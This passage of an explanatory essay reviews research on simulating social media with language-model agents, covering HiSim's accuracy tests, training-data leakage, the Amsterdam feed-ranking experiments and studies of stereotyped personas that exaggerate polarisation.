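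An agent that correctly retweets would then be counted as correct on both tests. The reconstruction above supports this reading, because correct retweets make up about 69.7%, 63.8% and 73.6% of all decisions, nearly the same as the content accuracies of 70.1%, 64.2% and 73.5%. That leaves almost no cases in which an agent wrote an original post of the right type.

In the MeToo sample, 78 of the 422 original posts are testimonies, such as first-person accounts by victims. Mou and colleagues note that agents have trouble writing these because they lack the person's offline experience. This is a serious gap in simulating MeToo, because the movement grew out of people telling what had happened to them.

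The researchers also report that the agents' text was similar to the real text, with cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.84. They don't compare this with the similarity between two strangers' tweets about the same movement, which could also be high because such tweets share a subject, a vocabulary and often a hashtag.

### The decisions that Twitter data leave out

In the single-turn test, Mou and colleagues restricted the agents to two of HiSim's five actions, posting and retweeting, because their data recorded nothing else. They had collected the data from lists of tweet IDs, and a like has no tweet ID. So they never checked an individual agent's likes, replies or decisions to do nothing against those of a real person.

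The most important omission from the test is the times when people did nothing. If someone scrolls through 200 tweets about MeToo and retweets two, the dataset contains only those two cases. The researchers can't simply add the other 198 as examples of doing nothing, because the data don't record what was on the person's screen. A missing retweet might mean that the person disliked the tweet, was busy, or never saw it. Because the test includes only cases in which the person reacted, an agent that reacts to everything it sees could still get a perfect score.

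The sample also leaves out some users who did post. Mou and colleagues removed responses with fewer than ten words, not counting hashtags and links, because such tweets are hard to label. They also removed bare reposts of news articles. A user who only wrote "so proud of all of them tonight" or only reposted a headline is therefore not in the test.

The 14-step runs did allow all five actions. But for those runs the researchers compared opinion scores, not the number of actions, so they did not check how often the agents stayed silent.

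### What the labels in the persona added

To see whether the persona mattered, Mou and colleagues ran two ablations of the single-turn test, one without the social traits (labels for activity and influence) and one without the communication role (such as amplifier or viewer).

| Behaviour accuracy | MeToo | *Roe* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 73.1% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Without social traits | 70.2% | 64.0% | 75.7% |
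| Without communication role | 70.1% | 61.1% | 77.3% |

Accuracy fell every time, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The researchers conclude that both elements help the agents match their users. The labels might help the model tell a frequent poster from a frequent retweeter, but they might instead just make every agent retweet more, which raises accuracy when the data is mostly retweets.

The roles seem to have both discouraged posts in general and helped to tell people apart. On *Roe*, they improved accuracy by discouraging posts. The same reconstruction gives about 1,417 original posts without the roles and 1,170 with them, and the agents without roles caught more of the 233 real posts, 125 instead of 102. On Black Lives Matter, the activity and influence labels helped to tell people apart, since the agents caught about 42 of the 84 real posts with them and only 27 without.

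Neither ablation removed the bio, political leaning or past tweets, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the persona produced the stance.

### Opinion over fourteen steps

Mou and colleagues have stronger evidence from the longer runs. For each movement, they compared each of the five opinion formulas alone with a hybrid, in which the same formula updates the opinions of the 700 ordinary users and GPT-3.5 plays the 300 core users. Both were meant to match the average opinion at each step, as measured from the real tweets. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and real curves, first for the formula alone and then for the hybrid.

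| Formula | MeToo | *Roe* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.48 → 0.70 | −0.78 → 0.36 | −0.44 → 0.12 |
| Hegselmann–Krause | 0.03 → 0.65 | −0.75 → −0.08 | −0.30 → −0.24 |
| Relative agreement | −0.07 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| Social judgement | 0.20 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Lorenz | −0.47 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

The hybrid does better in all 15 pairings, and two of the formulas on *Roe* had moved in nearly the opposite direction to the real curve. A second measure, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the two curves in time to line them up, then measures the remaining distance. It also favours the hybrid in all 15 pairings. The researchers had tuned the settings for the formulas alone, so any bias from the tuning probably worked against the hybrids.

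The exceptions concern the average level of opinion and its spread. The hybrid's average opinion was further from the real one in eight of the 15 pairings, including all three with Hegselmann–Krause. Its spread of opinion was less accurate in two, both on Black Lives Matter. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to take clear stances, which pushes the average too far towards support. The hybrids therefore matched the timing of rises and falls in opinion better than its average level.

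Part of that advantage comes from the news. The researchers inserted outside events at certain steps, such as the arrests in the *Roe* run, and the core users read about them. The formulas have no way to receive news. *SocioVerse2* describes the simulated curves as moving again when a new development arrives. A fairer comparison would use a formula that adds an outside influence on opinion at those same steps. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of using a language model from the benefit of knowing when something happened.

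The results also depend on the language model's temperature. Mou and colleagues ran the main simulations at temperature 0 and repeated them at 1. The correlation for bounded confidence on MeToo fell from 0.70 to 0.44, below the 0.48 of the formula alone, while the correlation for Lorenz on *Roe* rose from 0.76 to 0.88. At temperature 1, the hybrids still had the higher correlation in 14 of 15 pairings, but they did worse on dynamic time warping in eight. For each set of main results, the researchers generated the agents' posts only once and reran only the formulas, so their averages don't show how much of these changes is due to chance.

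The HiSim paper also describes two kinds of misbehaviour, without saying how common either was. Some agents tried to retweet the news item, and others retweeted themselves for several consecutive steps. The worst self-retweeters followed only accounts outside the 1,000 simulated users, so their pages contained nothing but their own posts. A real person in that position could still react to the rest of Twitter and to events offline.

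HiSim's advantage in tracking trends didn't carry over to a test by Zhou and colleagues, who built the rival system GASim. They ran HiSim on three new topics with 10,000 users, 100 of them played by a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. HiSim's correlations were −0.003 for the Trump–Russia investigation, −0.353 for a dispute over cotton from Xinjiang and 0.388 for alleged cheating in a mathematics competition. On each topic at least one plain formula did better, with correlations of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.65 respectively. On the first and third topics, though, HiSim's average opinion was closer to the real one than any of the formulas' averages. Zhou and colleagues had an interest in HiSim doing badly, and they ran it with a different model and a much smaller share of core users.

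### What the model already knew

HiSim's prompt gives the agent a date for the scene, such as noon on 7 January 2018, but neither a date nor a persona removes what the model learned in training. A model trained years later may have learned how MeToo developed, which arguments lasted and how people came to remember the Golden Globes protest. It can then write what a supporter would say in hindsight, so a simulated trend might match the real one partly because the model already learned what happened.

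OpenAI's pages for *GPT-3.5 Turbo* and for *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613*, its June 2023 long-prompt version, both give a training cutoff of 1 September 2021. The MeToo test period, in January 2018, and the Black Lives Matter period, in June 2020, came before the cutoff, so the model's training data could have included text about those events. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, too late for the training data to cover the decision.

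This makes *Roe* a small natural experiment, but an inconclusive one. The best hybrid beat the best formula by 0.24 on MeToo, 0.16 on Black Lives Matter and only 0.02 on *Roe*, as expected if memory had helped with the first two. But one formula happened to fit *Roe* very well by itself, which could also explain the small gap. When the gains are averaged over all five formulas, the gain on *Roe* falls between the other two.

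HiSim's prompt doesn't ask the model to ignore later events, and adding such an instruction would be of limited help. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models by telling them to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers as intended on 82.5% of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2% of questions where the later event mattered indirectly. One such indirect question is the year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model with a 2018 cutoff should answer 2020, because it can't know that a pandemic will delay them. If it answers 2021, it is still using what it knows about later events. Simulating an opinion is more like answering an indirect question, since nobody asks the agent directly how the movement turned out.

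Better instructions reduce the problem. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had the model first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts.

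The agent's stated reasons won't reliably reveal a leak either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events before their training cutoffs and some about later ones. Telling the models to forget what they knew closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets, and 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subject closest to HiSim's. Yet when the models wrote out their reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff.

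To rule out that the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which did not. The Brier score measures the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. On questions that neither model had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

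Leakage also affects opinions given in character. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told personas that they had never heard of an obscure product or organisation and had them rate it from 1 to 7. They paired each real item with an invented one that looked similar, such as "psyllium husk" with "Psyllyer humb". The personas always denied knowing the real item when asked, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones. The names could explain part of the difference, since the matching was imperfect. The study also had no human raters for comparison.

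*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It had models forecast real controversies after replacing every name and shifting all the dates by up to 180 days. Restoring the real names and dates improved the models' probability forecasts by only 1.0 point out of 100 on average. This suggests that remembering an event doesn't always help much when the prompt already contains a detailed timeline, although a model that recognised the event despite these changes would also show little improvement.

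Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of past views may need a model trained only on text from the period. Training a new model for every event would be expensive. Disguising the event is cheaper but would be awkward for HiSim, because the movement's name is also the hashtag in the posts.

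## Personas built from survey answers: the Amsterdam feed experiments

HiSim's personas summarise real Twitter accounts, so the simulation can only include people whose tweets the researchers have collected. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) instead bases its personas on the American National Election Studies (ANES), which survey a large, nationally representative sample of Americans about their politics and media habits. Törnberg's team drew 500 people from the 2020 survey who said they used Twitter, and wrote a persona for each. They had no tweets by these people, so they couldn't compare an agent's choices with those of the person it was based on. They wanted to compare three ways of choosing what appears in a feed.

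### From a questionnaire to a persona

A program converts each survey answer into a sentence. For a Biden voter, it writes "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020", and other sentences give gender, age, income class, religion, state, education and race. If a respondent skipped a question, the program leaves that sentence out.

ANES respondents also rate parties, politicians and social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The persona prompts include only strong feelings. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) follows the same practice and gives the cut-offs as 90 and above for "You love" and 10 and below for "You hate". A respondent who rates journalists at 89 therefore produces a persona with no stated feeling about them, although a rating of 90 would have put "You love" in every prompt.

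The program also adjusts each persona for how much the person talks about politics. For frequent talkers, it adds the line "You like to argue about politics". For people who never discuss politics, it drops their political attributes and describes interests such as fishing or hunting. Most of the 500 belong to no party and never discuss politics on social media.

GPT-3.5 then fills in what the survey didn't cover. The prompt asks for a name and "plausible personality traits" that fit the description, such as hobbies, favourite sports teams and specific political opinions. The persona mixes these inventions with the real answers, so it may include an opinion that the respondent declined to give, chosen because it seems typical of such a person.

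Two survey answers affect the simulation by means other than the persona text. The news sources a respondent reported using determine which stories the agent can share, and how often the respondent reported using social media determines how often the software selects the agent for a turn. HiSim's activity labels have no such direct effect.

As in HiSim, the dates are inconsistent. The simulated day is 1 July 2020, four months before the vote for Biden that some personas describe. Törnberg and colleagues chose the day because they thought it came just after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so that the data would cover the background but not later events. But if they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a September 2021 cutoff, the training data probably covered the election too.

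### Who follows whom

Each agent follows 30 others, and the links stay fixed. To choose them, the researchers first give every agent a partisanship score *P*, the difference between its thermometer ratings of the two parties divided by 100. It runs from −1 for the strongest Democrats to 1 for the strongest Republicans. The probability of a link between agents *i* and *j* is then proportional to

$$1 - |P_i - P_j|^H$$

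where *H* is a "homophily parameter", homophily being the tendency of similar people to connect. The paper doesn't give its value. Suppose *H* is 1. Ruth rates the Republicans at 20 and the Democrats at 80, so her score is −0.6. Sam's score is −0.4 and Carol's is 0.3. For Ruth and Sam the formula gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and for Ruth and Carol it gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so Ruth is eight times as likely to be connected to Sam.

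Raising *H* to 2 in the formula gives 0.96 and 0.19, which reduces Sam's advantage to about five times, although a higher homophily parameter should increase it. If two agents are more than 1 apart, the formula also gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. Perhaps a bracket is in the wrong place, or the code treats negative values as zero. Either way, the researchers built political sorting into this network before any agent acted.

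### Three feeds on one simulated day

At the start of the day, the software selects some agents to post and shows each one 15 news stories with short summaries, taken from the agent's own sources. On 1 July these included reports of students holding "COVID parties" in Alabama, Trump's attack on Black Lives Matter, and the cancellation of the minor league baseball season. Each agent has to share exactly one story with a comment. Other agents then take turns reading a feed, liking posts and writing one comment each, until about 150 of the 500 have done so.

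The three platforms differ only in what the feed shows:

- The first shows posts from followed accounts, ranked by likes plus comments.
- The second uses the same ranking but draws on posts from everyone.
- The third also draws on everyone's posts, but ranks each one by how many likes it has from the party opposed to its author's. Researchers call this kind of ranking a bridging algorithm.

An automated tool, Perspective API, rated the toxicity of the posts. To measure contact between the parties, the researchers used the E–I index, which is the number of interactions between parties minus the number within parties, divided by the total. It is −1 if all interactions are within parties and 1 if all are between them. The table also shows the index converted into the share of interactions that were between parties.

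| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across parties | Likes across parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% (E–I −0.89) | 1.5% (−0.97) |
| All accounts | 0.13 | 15% (−0.70) | 11% (−0.78) |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% (0.33) | 41% (−0.18) |

Opening the feed to everyone brought more contact and more hostility, while the bridging feed brought far more contact and the least hostility. Törnberg and colleagues noticed that the bridging feed favoured subjects that didn't divide neatly along party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music. That makes sense because agents are instructed to like only posts they endorse, so a post that gets likes from the other party is one both sides can accept.

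The comment prompt probably explains some of the hostility in the second feed. It tells the agent to pick a post that it strongly agrees or disagrees with, and allows it to "swear, criticize, threat, lie, and engage in personal attacks". Törnberg and colleagues attribute the rise in toxicity to agents answering posts from the other side that upset them, but the prompt asked for that kind of reaction. An agent couldn't read an irritating post and move on. The researchers report that this feed was about as toxic as the real Twitter, and add that models are normally more polite than people. The match therefore depends on the permission to be rude. All three feeds used the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fairer.

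The sample has more Democrats than Republicans, which may also account for some of the bridging effect. A Republican's post can get more likes from the other party simply because that party has more members, which would push Republican posts up the feed. Democrats would then write most of the comments on them, and each of those comments counts as crossing party lines. The share of cross-party comments could therefore pass one half without any agent becoming more open-minded.

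The paper gives one figure per feed with no margin of error, and the researchers had not yet asked people to judge the conversations. They call the evidence tentative and present the simulation as a way to explore possible outcomes before doing research with people.

### The 2025 platform

The 2023 experiment studied conversation on a fixed network. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) removed the conversation and let the network grow. They again used 500 agents with ANES personas, this time running on GPT-4o-mini. Each run lasted 10,000 time steps, with one randomly chosen agent acting at each step.

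On its turn, an agent reads ten posts and can repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's short biography and number of followers, then decides whether to follow them. It can't follow anyone otherwise, and it can't reply to or like posts. Reposts made up 52.5% of actions and new posts 47.4%, so agents seem to have almost always acted, unless these figures leave out idle turns.

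An agent considering a post sees ten headlines drawn at random from a collection of 210,000 and picks one, whereas in HiSim news is shared background. The agents here have no event in common, so researchers couldn't use this platform to study how people react to a court ruling. Because agents choose their headlines, the topic can depend on the persona. An agent described as a strong partisan can look for politics in each batch, while one described as a keen cook can share a recipe, and their choices fill other agents' feeds.

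Five of the ten posts in the basic feed come from accounts the agent follows. The software picks the other five from accounts the agent doesn't follow, favouring posts with many reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg ran this version five times and found three patterns that critics often blame on social media. The first is segregation. The follower network had an average E–I index of −0.84, so only about 8% of links between partisans crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users held 75–80% of all follower links, and a tenth of posts got 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

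The last pattern, called the "social media prism", is that more partisan users get more attention. The evidence for this is much weaker. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts, and in one of the five runs the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.11 means partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

### Six changes to the platform

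The researchers then tried six changes that others had proposed for real platforms. The first four in the table affect only the five posts from accounts the agent doesn't follow. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Version | What changes | Follows after a repost | Followers of the top user | Reposts of the top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | – | 73.6% | 203 | 243 |
| Chronological | Newest posts first | 69.5% | 56 | 57 |
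| Downplay dominant | Less-reposted posts favoured | 74.2% | 132 | 121 |
| Boost out-partisan | Posts from political opponents favoured | 77.1% | 188 | 181 |
| Bridging attributes | Posts rated high for empathy and reasoning favoured | 64.3% | 168 | 180 |
| Hide social statistics | No follower or repost counts | 81.5% | 190 | 169 |
| Hide biography | No biography before the follow decision | 68.5% | 192 | 200 |

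The chronological feed had the largest effect. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, because popular posts no longer got extra exposure. But the network remained just as segregated, and the link between partisanship and attention became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unsorted feed. Downplaying popular posts also reduced inequality, but by less, and had no measurable effect on segregation or the link between partisanship and attention.

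Showing agents more posts from their opponents had very little effect, because they kept engaging mainly with their own side. Hiding the statistics made agents repost and follow more freely, but neither this nor hiding biographies changed the network's structure much.

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention. It also reduced segregation the most, from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of cross-party links rose from 8% to 13%. But one of the five runs of the basic platform had also reached −0.74, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Attention became slightly more unequal because a small set of high-scoring posts received most of it.

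This result is hard to compare with the more encouraging one from the 2023 bridging feed because the two experiments were very different. The 2023 ranking counted likes from opponents and filled the whole feed, while the 2025 version used software to rate the wording of posts and controlled half of the feed. The 2025 experiment also looked at whether users followed opponents, which is a much bigger step than commenting on their posts, the outcome in 2023.

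Larooij and Törnberg describe their results as upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a company would. The results are upper bounds only if agents respond to a change at least as strongly as people do. An agent that hardly ever follows a political opponent in any version of the simulation may be less responsive than a person.

### What follows from a simple feed

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the three problems arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms", and that this challenges the common view that algorithms are the main cause. They suspect a deeper cause is how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, reposts determine whom others discover and follow, and those follows determine what people see next. If that is right, adjusting the feed won't help much.

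The basic platform, however, does have a recommendation algorithm. Half of every feed is posts by strangers, chosen because other users reposted them. Elsewhere in the paper, Larooij and Törnberg say more carefully that the platform lacks *complex* algorithms, and they describe the chronological version as the one that removes algorithmic recommendations. The chronological version is therefore the better test of their claim, and it only partly supports it. Segregation persists without the algorithm, but the top user loses almost three quarters of their followers, so the algorithm was responsible for much of the inequality on this platform.

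Even where a pattern survives, algorithms may still help produce it on real platforms. Larooij and Törnberg's own warning about grown patterns, from their review of the field a few months earlier, applies here too. The basic ranking is also far simpler than a commercial one, which predicts what each user will engage with, so the experiment can't measure how much commercial ranking adds.

The six changes also left in place the mechanism that the researchers blame. In every version, an agent could follow someone only after reposting them. To test whether reactive reposting drives segregation, researchers would have to break that connection, for instance by letting agents follow people from a search page, and see whether the network still splits. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes a simulation closer to what is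 needed. It combines each of four platform structures, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, with each of two ranking rules, so the effects of structure and ranking can be separated. Its main finding is that an algorithm's effect depends on the platform's structure.

Michailidis and colleagues include this requirement in a checklist for such studies. A claim about platform architecture needs "the architecture varied and the personas held fixed". Törnberg is one of the three authors, so this is partly a criticism of his own work.

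### Evidence from real users

Experiments with people suggest that ranking does affect at least some outcomes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. A browser extension rearranged what people saw on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. On average, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

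During the same election, a team led by the social psychologist William Brady compared an engagement-based feed with one that reduces the influence of the loudest users (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*). In Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*, Brady says that engagement algorithms are "selectively pushing content" that appeals to outrage and moral conflict. The study found that a redesign can curb this. The redesigned feed resembles the "downplay dominant" version of the Amsterdam platform, which had no measurable effect on how much attention partisans got. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports a controlled experiment in which changing the ranking changed the beliefs participants formed.

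These studies don't refute Larooij and Törnberg outright, because the studies measured feelings, beliefs and content, while the simulation measured who follows whom. A ranking could make people angrier without changing whom they follow. The field evidence is also mixed. Törnberg and colleagues cite a 2023 Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues, which found that reshared posts spread political news without detectably changing people's beliefs. But the other field studies show that changing the feed can affect real users more than the simulation would lead a platform designer to expect.

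### Caveats, objections and a reply

Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point. They note that language models are black boxes with their own biases, and say that validation is a persistent problem. They repeated the basic runs with two other models, a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, and got the same patterns. But each run took several hours, so they could not systematically try other settings.

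Those settings can affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an echo-chamber simulation in which 100 agents with fixed opinions argue about regulating AI. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 54.2% to 56.8%. A modest increase in how often like-minded agents were connected at the start had a larger effect, raising that share from 46.2% to 54.2%, so that most interactions were within camps instead of between them.

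Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stricter checks. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends or rejects a policy needs the most. *Can We Fix Social Media?* has caveats cautious enough for the first group. But it also offers an explanation for the roots of segregation, and its verdict on the six changes could easily influence policy.

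Another objection is that training data may leak into the results, as it may in HiSim. A 2025 paper by Barrie and Törnberg, listed in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), is titled "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage". GPT-4o-mini was very probably trained on a great deal of writing about partisan echo chambers. When it is told to play a strong Democrat choosing whom to follow on the Amsterdam platform, it may reproduce the partisan behavior described in that writing. Repeating the runs with other models doesn't settle this, because those models were trained on much of the same material.

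Törnberg has since made the case again without a language model, which avoids that problem. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), simple agents leave a community only when almost everyone around them disagrees. Each departure makes the community more uniform, which drives out more of the minority, and the population ends up strongly segregated. Under some conditions, a personalised feed reduces segregation because it keeps members of the minority content enough to stay. The agents' rules are visible. Törnberg also adds some evidence from Reddit, where users whose language was further from a community's norm were more likely to leave.

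This supports the broad conclusion that segregation doesn't require an algorithm, but the mechanism is different, since agents on the 2025 platform can't leave and don't unfollow anyone. It also doesn't show how much of that platform's segregation came from the personas, many of which state which party the agent supports and whom it hates. When Michailidis and colleagues removed such statements and kept the platform the same, many more links crossed party lines.

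## Stereotyped personas and the polarisation they produce

If the partisan statements in a persona make an agent more partisan than the survey respondent it is based on, the segregation on the Amsterdam platform may come from the personas rather than from the platform.

### Caricature and how to measure it

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) brought the idea of caricature into research on simulated people, and later work on stereotyped agents builds on it. The paper takes its definition from older, general writing on caricature, in which a caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart and so makes the subject easier to recognise. In a simulation, the agent exaggerates what distinguishes its group and writes less about the topic. GPT-4 kept to the topic when it wrote a forum comment about computers and electronics as "a person", but wrote about issues of identity when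 given the persona of a nonbinary person.

To measure this, Cheng and colleagues generated three sets of 100 comments. For the first, they specified both a persona and a topic, such as a conservative writing about health. For the second, they kept the topic but described the writer only as a "person". For the third, they kept the persona but gave no topic.

The first measure, individuation, is how accurately a classifier can tell the first set of comments from the second. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the comments and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the persona made no detectable difference and the comments can't be caricatures. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since groups do differ on some topics.

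The second measure, exaggeration, is whether the comments are closer to the topic or to the persona. The software finds the words that distinguish the topic-only comments from the persona-only ones. From the vectors for those words it computes a direction that runs from "about the topic" to "typical of the persona". It then calculates how far along that direction the first set lies:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

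Here *s* is a set's average cosine similarity to that direction. Suppose the topic-only comments average −0.20, the persona-only comments 0.30, and the conservative's comments on health 0.10. The score is (0.10 + 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6. A score of 0 would mean the comments read like anyone's comments on health, and a score of 1 would mean they read like the conservative's comments when no topic is given.

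Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version, such as "cars" and "overcoming a fear of driving". Their classifier identified every persona more often than chance, though "man" and "woman" were harder to identify than the rest. Exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships than for specific ones. When the researchers narrowed the topic of health in five stages, the exaggeration score fell. Simulated tweets also showed less exaggeration when topics were more specific.

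An agent that replies to a particular post should therefore be less of a caricature than one that can post about anything. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations, repeated the test with GPT-3.5 in about 20 minutes.

The exaggeration score is seriously limited because it compares GPT-4's writing only with other GPT-4 writing. If real conservatives often bring politics into a discussion of health, an accurate imitation of them would get a high score. The score can also miss stereotypes. "Woman" scored as one of the least caricatured personas, but when the prompt gave no topic, one of its comments was a rave review of a new vacuum cleaner.

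### From one survey answer to a standing instruction

*CoMPosT* examined comments one at a time, while Michailidis and colleagues studied what happens when caricatured agents read, repost and follow one another. They begin their explanation with how a survey answer becomes part of a persona.

The paper's sample persona is a 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Biden and likes wine tasting, art galleries and podcasts. She is described as "a strong Democrat" but considers herself only "slightly liberal". Her profile lists four things she loves and three she hates, including the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun lobby.

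The software turned the respondent's thermometer rating of the NRA, which was 10 or less, into a line saying that she hates the NRA. Ratings of 0 and 10 therefore produce the same line. The survey also didn't record whether she thought about the NRA every day or hadn't thought about it for a year.

The statement then goes into the prompt every time the software calls the model for this agent. With 500 agents and 5,000 steps, each agent gets about ten turns, and a turn on which it reposts something needs an extra call for the follow decision. A real person like the analyst could scroll past a baseball story without thinking about guns, but the agent's prompt includes her hatred of the NRA even when the choice is between a baseball headline and a recipe.

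The prompt doesn't specify how much the statement should count. In the older opinion models, the researcher sets the strength of each influence as a number. Here the language model has to infer it, and language models tend to write text that fits whatever is in the prompt. According to research that Michailidis and colleagues cite, even a line such as "You never talk about politics" may lead the model to bring up politics.

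Suppose the analyst reposts a story about a hospital and sees that its author's biography mentions hunting and the NRA. A person might still follow the author for the hospital news. An agent with a standing instruction to hate the NRA probably won't, so one link between the parties never forms. If hundreds of agents do the same, the network splits along party lines.

Michailidis and colleagues call this problem salience and offer it as a possible explanation. Their experiment tests whether the partisan statements matter, but it can't prove that salience is the reason.

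### Removing the party from the persona

The researchers kept the 2025 Amsterdam platform and changed only the wording of the personas. They ran each setting ten times with different random seeds. Runs with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2 used 500 agents and 5,000 steps. Runs with GPT-5.4-mini used only 200 agents and 2,000 steps because of the cost, which still gives each agent about ten turns. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with a feed that favours posts by political opponents. The other models and a chronological feed gave consistent results.

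Each agent has two texts. Its internal persona goes into its own prompts, and no other agent sees it. Its public biography, of up to 140 characters, is what other agents read when deciding whether to follow it. The researchers removed three kinds of statement, in this order:

1. what the agent loves and hates
2. which party it belongs to
3. how it voted in 2020

The removals are cumulative, so all three are gone by the last condition. The researchers removed the statements first from the biographies alone, then from both texts. They kept ideology, important issues, demographics and hobbies throughout. In the last condition, the analyst's persona no longer mentions Biden or the Democrats, but it still describes a slightly liberal Californian with a graduate degree who worries about health care and race relations.

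### Polarised before they meet

Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire about the two parties. The software sent each question in a separate call, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

The first part used the feeling thermometer to measure how much higher each agent rated its own party than the other. With full personas, the average gap was 15 points larger than among the survey respondents on whom the agents were based. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap down to the survey's level. One likely reason is that a rating of 90 becomes "You love Democrats" in the persona, and the model then converts that statement into a rating closer to 100.

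In the second part, the agents judged whether members of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. With full personas, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. The survey has no comparable questions, but it is hard to believe that 500 Americans would be so unanimous, especially since the agents could answer "don't know".

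Removing the love and hate statements did not change these answers. They softened only when the party label was also removed. The same was true of the third part, which asked agents whom they would follow. The table compares the questionnaire answers with the links that agents later formed on the platform.

| Removed from the persona | Thermometer gap | Traits and stated follows | Links across parties |
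|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points above the survey | Most partisan | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Also the party | Below the survey | Less partisan | Largest increase; Republican agents come close to a real network |
| Also the 2020 vote | Below the survey | 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents would follow an opponent | Democratic agents come close too |

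### What happened on the platform

Editing the public biographies that other agents see made little difference, and agents still connected mainly with their own side. Removing the statements about loves, hates and party from the internal personas in the agents' own prompts changed the network a great deal, and significantly more links crossed party lines.

The edits also weakened the link between partisanship and reposts, so at least part of the "social media prism" depends on the wording of the personas.

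Michailidis and colleagues compared the networks with two studies of Twitter to judge which version was realistic. Halberstam and Knight studied 2.2 million political tweets from the 2012 election and found cross-party following of 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives. Gopal and colleagues studied about 4,000 American legislators and found that 21.5% of the connections among them were between parties.

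The first group consists of people who follow politicians and the second of politicians, so neither resembles the general public. Both periods were also unusual, since one was an election year and the other fell during the pandemic. Michailidis and colleagues use the figures as rough reference points and don't claim that a persona matching them is correct.

No persona matched the real data on every measure. The version that gets the thermometer gap right has almost no links between parties. Once Democratic agents form a realistic number of such links, their thermometer gap is smaller than that of the real respondents. In the questionnaire, 46.0% of Democratic agents say they would follow a Republican, well above the 33% for liberals on Twitter, though the first figure is a stated intention and the second is behaviour. Fully edited Republican agents are also more reluctant than Democratic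 ones to follow an opponent. That fits the 2012 data, but a more recent field experiment on Twitter found that the two parties favour their own side equally.

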